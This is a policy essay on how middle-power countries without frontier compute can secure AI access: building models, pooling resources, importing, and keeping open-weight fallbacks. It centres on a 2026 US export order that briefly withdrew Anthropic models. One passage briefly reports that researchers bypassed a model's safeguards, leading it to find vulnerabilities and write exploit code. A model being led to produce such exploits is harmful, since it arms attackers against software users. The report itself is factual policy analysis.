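# AI strategies for middle powers without frontier compute

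## What is an AI middle power, and what does it lack?

An AI middle power is an advanced or regionally important economy that hosts no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In practice, the term covers countries outside the United States and China, such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, France, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Their firms and ministries use AI, their governments regulate it, and a few of these countries make equipment that frontier developers depend on. But the companies that build the best models are under another government's authority, and most of the computing power is also in other countries.

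In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count a jurisdiction as a middle power if no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations. They took this threshold from a California law on frontier AI and relied on outside estimates of how much computing each model had needed. France and Canada come closest to exceeding it. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold.

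The line is a proxy for ability, based on the number of operations used in training, so a company that trained more efficiently could reach the frontier without crossing it. A direct test of ability would probably sort countries the same way, though, since American companies make the most powerful models and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals.

Other writers use the term more loosely. Schwab and colleagues trace one common usage to the policy analyst Anton Leicht, for whom middle powers are the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. They object to selecting countries by wealth, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, uses the term more broadly still. It includes any country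 that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aims to influence how others develop, deploy and govern AI. Because this definition depends on a country's aims, it covers nearly all of the dozens of governments with an AI strategy.

Position is the more useful criterion here because it identifies what these countries lack. But it groups very different countries together, and a strategy that suits the Netherlands may be no use to Kenya. Schwab and colleagues scored their sample on economic weight, defence, computing infrastructure, diplomacy and similar measures, and scores ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

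### The value chain, layer by layer

A model is a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, large numbers of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights until the model's output improves. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A country that has never trained a model can still run inference on its own soil if it can obtain the weights.

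A middle power often can't run its own copy of a leading AI model. The developers of most leading American models keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy that the developer can't switch off. The hardware requirements can be large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer.

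Training and inference sit near the end of a long sequence of activities, the AI value chain:

- Materials and equipment come first: silicon wafers, chemicals, and the machines that print circuits. Japanese firms are strong in materials. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest circuits.
- Chip designers decide how a processor works but mostly do not manufacture it. Nvidia, an American company, leads in AI processors.
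- Chip factories, known as foundries, make the processors to order. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, with Nvidia among its clients. South Korean companies lead in the fast memory that AI processors need beside them.
- Data centres house the chips and supply them with power and cooling. American cloud companies dominate outside China.
- Model developers do the training. The best closed models come from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba among them, lead in open weights.
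- Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers test their own models, and a few public bodies do so too, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Use is everything that firms, governments and individuals then do with the models. No country has a lock on this layer.

Middle powers are well represented at the start of this list and towards its end. They lack the frontier compute in the middle, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to develop frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and all other countries share the rest, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper draws on an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

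None of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had produced a model above the study's threshold. This is partly because they chose jurisdictions with no frontier developer, but the list includes the obvious candidates: Britain, France, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel, India and the UAE.

Britain is an awkward case among AI middle powers. DeepMind, one of the world's most successful AI laboratories, started in London, and Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. After such a sale, the researchers can stay in the country while a foreign company controls their models. Chatham House now counts the sale as a "major strategic loss".

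Money follows a similar pattern. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford AI Index figures showing that private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025. They say the cost of leading-edge training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A middle power that doesn't increase its spending therefore falls further behind.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

In the summer of 2026, two of the best AI models were unavailable for nineteen days, except to a few approved partners towards the end. Before then, one could argue that what middle powers lacked didn't matter much, because anyone with a credit card could buy access to the best models.

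On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Foreign governments had reason to feel included. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that, less than two weeks before the events that followed, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

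At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

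The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

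On 26 June a second Commerce letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. The approved partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI around the same time to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

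The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. Mythos returned only for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating with the government over its international partners.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identified the episode as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model. Export controls are laws that require a government licence to supply a good, technology or service to foreigners. Commerce imposed them through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that creates a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular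 buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner.

The order also depended on treating remote use of a model as an export, and the legal basis for that is uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that took the opposite view of cloud software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the suit was still pending when the government lifted the controls. The United States has therefore asserted this power and seen a company obey within hours,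 but it is unclear whether a court would uphold it. The answer would have been little help to a hospital or a bank in Toronto on 13 June.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can remove a hosted model at any time without notice, and that the customer's contract usually provides no remedy. The US government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

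The ban's quick end is only partly reassuring. Rozenshtein noted at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, so Washington had its own reasons to settle. But much of the pressure came from the shutdown hitting American customers as hard as foreign ones. A developer that could verify nationality could cut off only foreigners, which would do far less harm to the United States, and such a ban might last much longer than nineteen days.

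### Sorting countries into tiers

The June order treated Britain and Belarus alike, but an earlier American rule had tried to distinguish between such countries when controlling chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended licensing of advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under a US arms embargo faced near-total restriction, and everyone else faced caps on the computing power they could import. Of the nine typical middle powers named at the outset, India and the UAE were in the capped group and the other seven were in the favoured one.

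The tiers never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Most of the rule, including the control on weights, was formally repealed only on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out. Many accounts date the repeal to the May 2025 announcement instead.

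The United States still applies different chip export rules to different countries. The November rule that repealed the tiers also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that buyers there might divert them. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, so an American cloud provider in Singapore can import chips on easier terms than a Singaporean one. In July 2026, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the UAE favourable export treatment.

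### Four options and two questions

Governments have responded to this dependence with plans for "sovereign AI", a phrase that can mean anything from a national chip factory to a clause in a procurement contract. It matters which layer of the chain a state controls, and how firmly. Chatham House groups the possible strategies into four types.

- To specialise is to become indispensable in one segment of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML.
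- To align is to commit to one superpower's technology in return for privileged access, which is what the UAE has done with the United States.
- To share is to pool money, infrastructure, rules and bargaining with other middle powers, on the model of the European Union.
- To hedge is to combine AI from several foreign suppliers while building domestic strength where independence is essential, roughly Japan's approach.

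Most countries mix these approaches. Specialising is the most ambitious for a country acting alone, because it could make the dependence mutual. It rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a middle power can keep a niche, meaning a single activity in the value chain in which it specialises, despite richer rivals and foreign buyers. The second is that holding a niche brings leverage, meaning the ability to get another state or company to change a decision because it depends on that country.

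Britain's experience in June 2026 is a reason to ask separately whether a middle power can hold a niche and whether that niche gives it leverage. Its AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, a role few other countries had. British users still lost access to the model on 12 June, along with everyone else.

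## Could middle powers build frontier models, alone or together?

A country that wants to avoid a repeat of June 2026 could try to have a company subject to its own laws train a frontier model domestically. No middle power has managed this. People usually blame cost, and reasonably so, although the training run itself is a surprisingly small part of the total cost.

### The price of competing

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) days after the American order. He estimated that setting up a frontier company from nothing would cost allied governments about $500 billion over four years. Leicht, who is not a specialist in chips or data centres, warned that his figures could be well off, though he trusted the order of magnitude.

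| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres (3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, 5–6 gigawatts) | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Power generation, grid work and energy bills | $13 billion |
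| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items come to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The top line is about $50 billion per gigawatt, with about half a million chips on a one-gigawatt site. Leicht assumed that a newcomer would pay more than experienced builders do. The total is still modest by the industry's standards. Brookings (2026) puts the expected combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at over $700 billion for 2026, much of it on AI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster.

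The final training run costs a tiny fraction of these sums. If a Blackwell-class chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a little under half its rated speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. By Leicht's figures, an installed chip costs around $95,000, or $2.70 an hour over four years, so the run uses about $75 million of hardware time. The whole fleet in his estimate could perform that many operations in nine hours.

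Most of a lab's computing power goes on work that outsiders never see. Researchers test ideas in many smaller runs, generate training data and put the model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and a reward signal reinforces what works. They also run AI agents that write much of the lab's code. Leicht therefore dismisses the few million dollars quoted for the final training run of some Chinese models. The figure may be correct, but it leaves out nearly everything a company needs to get that far. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative rather than measured example of a lab that spends 66 per cent of its computing on improving capabilities.

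Salaries are high because a state-backed newcomer, with no fast-rising shares to offer, would have to pay in cash what American labs pay in stock and compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving. Leicht allows for about seven founders on guaranteed packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year, and 3,000 other technical staff.

### Does the size of the training run still matter?

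Two years ago, the training run looked like the obstacle. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) noted that training GPT-4 had taken 2×10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski's growth rate for training costs also comes from a 2024 study. These trends are out of date and a poor guide to what a capable model needs.

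Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning, and many took far fewer, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. That is at most five times the figure for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

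The threshold Schwab and colleagues use to define a middle power puts most of the 2026 Claude models on the same side as Mistral's and Cohere's, so those two companies are behind for some reason other than the size of their largest training run.

The largest models may be exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion that began in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26, and he guessed 3×10^26 for Fable 5. On the cost assumptions above, that would still be under $250 million of hardware time, which a rich country could afford.

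A country can't easily buy the skill to train a model like Claude with 10^26 operations. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Three older Claude models show that much of a model's improvement can come from outside the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but their scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now maintains thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Designing them takes people and failed attempts, which the operation count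 of the finished model doesn't include.

### How far behind would a smaller budget leave a country?

South Korea has already trained a large model from scratch, which gives a sense of the scale a serious national effort can reach. A consortium led by SK Telecom built A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, uses 33 billion of them at a time, and was trained on about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which puts its training at about 2×10^24 operations, one fiftieth of 10^26.

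A more ambitious country that can afford one twentieth of a frontier run can wait for better methods to close the gap. If the computing needed for a given result falls by a constant factor each year, the wait in years is log(20) divided by the log of that factor.

- Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The wait is then 1.67 years, or about 20 months.
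- If the computing needed halves only every eight months, the country has to wait for 4.3 halvings, or about 35 months.

After 20 or 35 months the country can match today's frontier run, but the leaders will have improved too. If they apply the same better methods to runs of today's size, they remain a factor of twenty ahead and the lag stays the same. If frontier runs also triple in size each year while the country's do not grow, the country will be about 26 months behind after three years, even with sixfold annual efficiency gains.

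The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the country gets the better methods promptly and for free. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall finding, which AP (2026) summarised as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

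Secrecy makes a large difference over time. If a leading lab's efficiency improves sixfold a year while the country's engineers, working from published methods, only halve the compute they need every eight months, a twentyfold gap grows to ninetyfold in two years.

Small training runs may also benefit less from the methods that do become public. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some techniques save little computing in small runs but a great deal in large ones. It discusses a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes most past gains in the first stage of training to a handful of such techniques. If that pattern holds, a sixfold yearly gain at the frontier is worth less to a country working at a twentieth of the scale.

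A middle power trying to follow the frontier also cannot see exactly where it is, because the most capable models may be unreleased. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while Fable 5.2, its best model on sale, scored 179.4.

So 20 months is about the best case for a country with a twentieth of the computing power, and that depends on a steady flow of know-how from the frontier. The know-how comes mainly from people who leave the leading labs. Leicht describes hiring them as "somewhat legal industrial espionage", and he expects it to work less well as labs keep their teams apart and hand more of the research to AI agents.

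### What national programmes have built

Governments have been trying for several years, mostly on far smaller budgets. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index by the Washington think tank CNAS that was updated in August, lists 184 government-backed projects. About three-fifths build infrastructure such as data centres, and a third involve models. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment governments have disclosed, though the figures include both announced plans and money already spent.

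Most countries with a model project take someone else's open-weight model and train it further on local data. Only 21 projects train from scratch, though that is more than twice the number at the end of 2024. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) judges that all of these lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, less than a fortieth of Kimi K3's count.

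Models behind the frontier can still be useful, for example to a government that wants to keep confidential documents in-house. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate such documents. The adapted model does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

More than three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. According to CNAS, a national data centre shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, but those projects may still use foreign chips.

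The pattern holds in the best-funded countries:

- South Korea's A.X K1 is open-weight and free for commercial use, and a local chip company belongs to the consortium. SK Telecom nevertheless trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia processors, over 73 days.
- In the UAE, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained the largest of its early Falcon models in 2023 on Amazon's cloud. The emirate's $3.5 billion government AI cloud runs on Oracle's systems and Nvidia's chips.
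- India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and launched the Sarvam and Param2 models at its AI summit in February 2026. Chatham House puts its national strategy at $1.25 billion, the same sum that Anthropic pays each month for Colossus.
- Japan is one of the two biggest spenders. Infrastructure such as the economy ministry's cloud programme is part of its effort, and American suppliers dominate that layer.

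The European Union plans a larger investment of €20 billion in computing centres. Chatham House puts this at about 5 per cent of the size of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. At $50 billion a gigawatt, €20 billion would buy less than half a gigawatt. Leicht counts the largest of these centres, which the EU calls "gigafactories", among the good ideas that the European Commission has watered down.

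Private companies have come closer to the frontier than the state programmes. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* ranks Mistral as the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight lab outside the United States and China. Countries including Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have national models built wholly or partly on its work. But the most recent of the six such projects, Poland's, dates from February 2025, even though European politicians talked about AI sovereignty for much of that year.

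Early in 2026, Leicht described Mistral and Cohere as fast followers, which cheaply copy what works at the frontier some months later. He doubted that this would stay affordable, since the cost of following rises with the cost of frontier development while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. He also warned that a minister who has put a few hundred million into a national champion will want to believe that it is going well, and may push hospitals and firms into using a weaker product to keep the company in business. He advised supporting such companies modestly, without making foreign models harder to buy.

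### An allied frontier company

Leicht thinks no single country could pay for his $500 billion project or withstand the American pressure it would attract. The core members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for their security.

The company would be organized like an American lab, led by a small group of respected researchers, with sites in several countries. It would absorb people and technology from Mistral, Cohere and others but not keep those companies' structures, since top researchers see them as having failed. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" as its channel to the company, but officials would have no role in the technical work. Treasuries would bear most of the early risk and own the shares, roughly as European governments did with the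 aircraft maker Airbus. A government that left early would forfeit its stake.

The case for middle powers building frontier models rests on the premises that the best models will decide economic and military contests and that the United States can't be relied on to share them. Leicht argues that any country that accepts both premises needs a frontier model of its own, and that a fast follower would not be enough. If the United States withholds the best models, a second-best model offers no protection, and if it shares them, importing is cheaper than following.

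That argument leaves out the cases in between, such as June 2026, when Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. A broader order would have removed those too, and a domestic model two years behind the frontier would then have been very valuable. Leicht made a similar point a few months earlier, when he suggested that European allies could sustain a company like Mistral as a joint fallback.

He expects the United States to resist. It could refuse export licences for the three million chips, and would have an obvious reason to, since it had just decided that Fable was too dangerous to sell freely abroad. American labs could also withhold their coding agents. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models, and a lab without good agents works much more slowly. Beyond AI, Washington could impose tariffs or cut back intelligence sharing, including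 over Ukraine. Leicht told Reed (2026) a week after the order that no clever AI policy would deal with such threats.

He proposes a "coercion shield" against a chip ban. The coalition would threaten to withhold the lithography machines, materials and perhaps memory chips that American AI depends on. The threat is really aimed at Nvidia, which would lose supplies and should therefore lobby to keep selling to the coalition. This would use the members' best bargaining assets to protect a company that might fail anyway.

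The timetable is also tight. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of launch, but he told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. Until then the company would rely on rented clusters and on government supercomputers diverted from university research. There is capacity to rent, since the leading labs together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. But their share is growing. Leicht reckons that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the price, which would reach $600 billion by December 2026.

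Kaplan's figures, published six months after the proposal, don't lower that price much, because single training runs were never a large part of it. But they make the hiring plan more important. If a small team knows how to train a frontier model with 10^26 operations, recruiting that team may be worth more than another gigawatt of computing capacity.

In 2025 Leicht advised middle powers against trying to build frontier models. "Don't get into a race you can't win", he wrote. He said they should buy enough computing to run essential models at home and otherwise invest in things AI-driven growth would need, such as chip equipment, robotics and factories. By March 2026 his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, had published a post entitled "Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?", and by June he had estimated the cost of the whole project. He still prefers access deals with the United States and still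 thinks the project probably won't happen. But he is less confident than he was that Washington would honour such deals, and he would turn to the project if they failed.

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, accepts Leicht's premises but suggests that the same coalition should first pool its chokepoints to bargain for access to American models. The United States might break up the coalition one member at a time, but it could do that to Leicht's project too, and learning whether the coalition holds through bargaining would cost far less than $500 billion. If the coalition held but the bargaining failed, its members could then build the model. He also thinks AI may split into many specialised systems, which would make a huge bet on one general model a mistake.

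In 2024, Belfield proposed another kind of joint project, a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier models together. The allies would share the cost and have no trouble getting chips. But the United States would lead the partnership, so it would offer little protection against an order like the one of 12 June.

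## Is it enough to import AI and use it well?

Middle powers already import most of their AI. The cheapest strategy is to keep importing it and get more out of it than other countries do. Leicht and Ball (2026) made the case for this in *The Race Worth Winning*, four months before Leicht put a price on a frontier company. They argue that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier models, but can compete, and even lead, in fitting those models into their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, middle powers have working bureaucracies and industries to transform.

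In the summary that the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, published in February 2026, the two name four problems for a country that takes this route:

- Access: which contracts, technical arrangements and institutions can guarantee a lasting supply of imported frontier AI?
- Institutional change: how can a government reshape its public sector so that AI can transform it?
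- Economic bottlenecks: where can the country hold a position in the AI economy valuable enough to protect its income and tax base?
- Redistribution: how can it support its citizens when income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from the importing country to the countries that build AI?

The redistribution problem is worse for importers. Suppose a firm replaces €60,000 of paid work a year with €10,000 of imported AI, and the state taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 25 per cent. The state's revenue from that work drops from €24,000 to €12,500, and it may have to support the person who used to do the work until they find another job. If they do find one, the country is probably better off overall.

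Adoption doesn't fully replace specialisation, because a country that holds a bottleneck earns money from other countries' AI use as well as its own. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* describes a bottleneck as a sector that stands between AI progress and its effects in the real world. For this reason, the leading advocates of adoption also want countries to have a niche.

### What has adoption delivered so far?

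There is little evidence yet that this strategy pays off for a whole country. The Ukrainian foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes Ukraine's rise from 102nd to fifth in the world for digital government services in six years. Ukrainians have digital passports and can register a business or marry online. But little of this needs AI, so it is better evidence of how fast a state can change its habits than of what AI adds.

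India has concentrated on putting models to use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe government-supported models such as Sarvam, which is trained on Indian languages and now used in health and education services. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) draws on India and the UAE to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but they need not depend on the United States or China. Ukraine's ranking and India's deployments don't show whether AI has increased output.

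Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation heavily for security saved an average of more than $2 million per data breach. But these organisations may simply be better run, and the figure covers only security.

Governments can also lose the gains through poor execution. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held five days after the June 2026 order, reports that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Buying local products for political reasons can also reduce the gains. Leicht jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting failing to log in to a home-grown substitute for Zoom, and then use the phone.

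### Can sellers overcharge buyers or cut them off?

Leicht distinguishes three things a foreign supplier might do: raise prices, like a predatory software company; restrict supply, like the oil cartel OPEC; or cut buyers off altogether, as Russia has done with gas.

Overcharging is the least worrying of these at present, because cheap alternatives limit what the leading companies can charge. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an open model available in September was two points behind Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30 per cent of the price. A seller can therefore charge a large premium only for work that the cheaper models can't do.

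Access to AI can also come with political conditions. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for its partnership with the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters in August, to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI. In the draft, the department warns them that membership of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Nobody outside the government knows whether the letter will be sent. If it were, countries might have to give up some of their joint projects to keep favorable terms.

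The supply of AI to foreign buyers could tighten without any hostility towards them. A developer short of chips has to choose between using them to serve a foreign hospital, serve American customers or train a new model. In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicted in May 2026 that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. So far, governments have done more than markets to decide who gets access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have accepted government approval of who may buy their most advanced systems. A June executive order also set up a standing review of frontier models before release.

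The June withdrawal showed that a supplier can cut buyers off, but it is poor evidence that leverage would have protected them. Dutch users lost Fable along with everyone else, although the American chip industry can't do without the Dutch company ASML. But the ban lasted only nineteen days, which gave governments little time to use their bargaining position. A longer ban on only selected countries would be a better test of whether leverage works.

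All buyers have some protection because they pay. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw. But the June order showed that a government can override those reasons.

### Four ways to keep access

A government can seek guarantees, use several suppliers, run models on its own territory and store open weights. Each measure protects against different failures. The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski, who do not estimate the cost of guarantees or second suppliers.

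| Safeguard | Indicative cost | Covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or contract guarantees | No estimate | Withdrawal without notice or consultation | A government that breaks its word |
| Several suppliers | No estimate | Price rises, the failure of one company, an order against one developer | An order against all American developers, if every supplier is American |
| Domestic inference capacity | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Shortage or closure of foreign data centres | Loss of the model itself, or a ban on new chips |
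| Stored open weights | Single-digit millions of dollars to adapt each model | Withdrawal of any hosted model | Work that needs the frontier, and the ageing of the stored model |

Woodward and Rogoyski have in mind guarantees like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Leicht proposes a more commercial version, "compute for access", in which a government and a developer sign a long-term agreement built around data centres. The developer promises the state certain capabilities and sets the terms on which private firms can buy. OpenAI already makes deals with countries, but most of these deals are too small to supply a whole economy. Leicht thought the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal came closest to his proposal, but it had stalled by the time he wrote.

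Guarantees depend on trust, and participants in the Stanford workshop doubted that other countries see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Without trust, its assurances matter less than mutual leverage. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades.

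The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects to the whole approach in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She argues that European governments would give American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for data centres, and end up more captive than before. The June order gives her argument some support. Firms that reached Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as direct customers, because the legal duty fell on the developer. Hosting a data centre in Frankfurt would not have changed this, so trading compute for access can help with a squeeze but does little against a cut-off.

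Spreading purchases across suppliers is easier to arrange. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two, preferably one under American jurisdiction and one under Chinese, plus an open-weight fallback. Organisations must also build their software so that one model can replace another, and rehearse the switch. They concede that using several suppliers may look expensive, but say many firms already do so because of price changes and rapid turnover among models.

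Domestic inference is the expensive part, but it costs far less than training. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run Kimi K3. Leicht's frontier budget implies $95,000 per installed chip, so one copy needs about $6 million of hardware, and $100 million pays for about sixteen copies. Each copy can serve many people at once, so sixteen copies might cover a government's most sensitive work, but not a national economy. The country also needs people who can test and run the models, and Woodward and Rogoyski allow tens of millions of dollars a year for this.

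Britain has bought much of this package. Its public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second) within a year of January 2025, and a British consortium planned to release a national open-weight model in late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain on its own still can't buy continuous access to American frontier models.

### How good is the open-weight fallback?

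Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from three months to ten. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so a country that refuses Chinese models is almost three months further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

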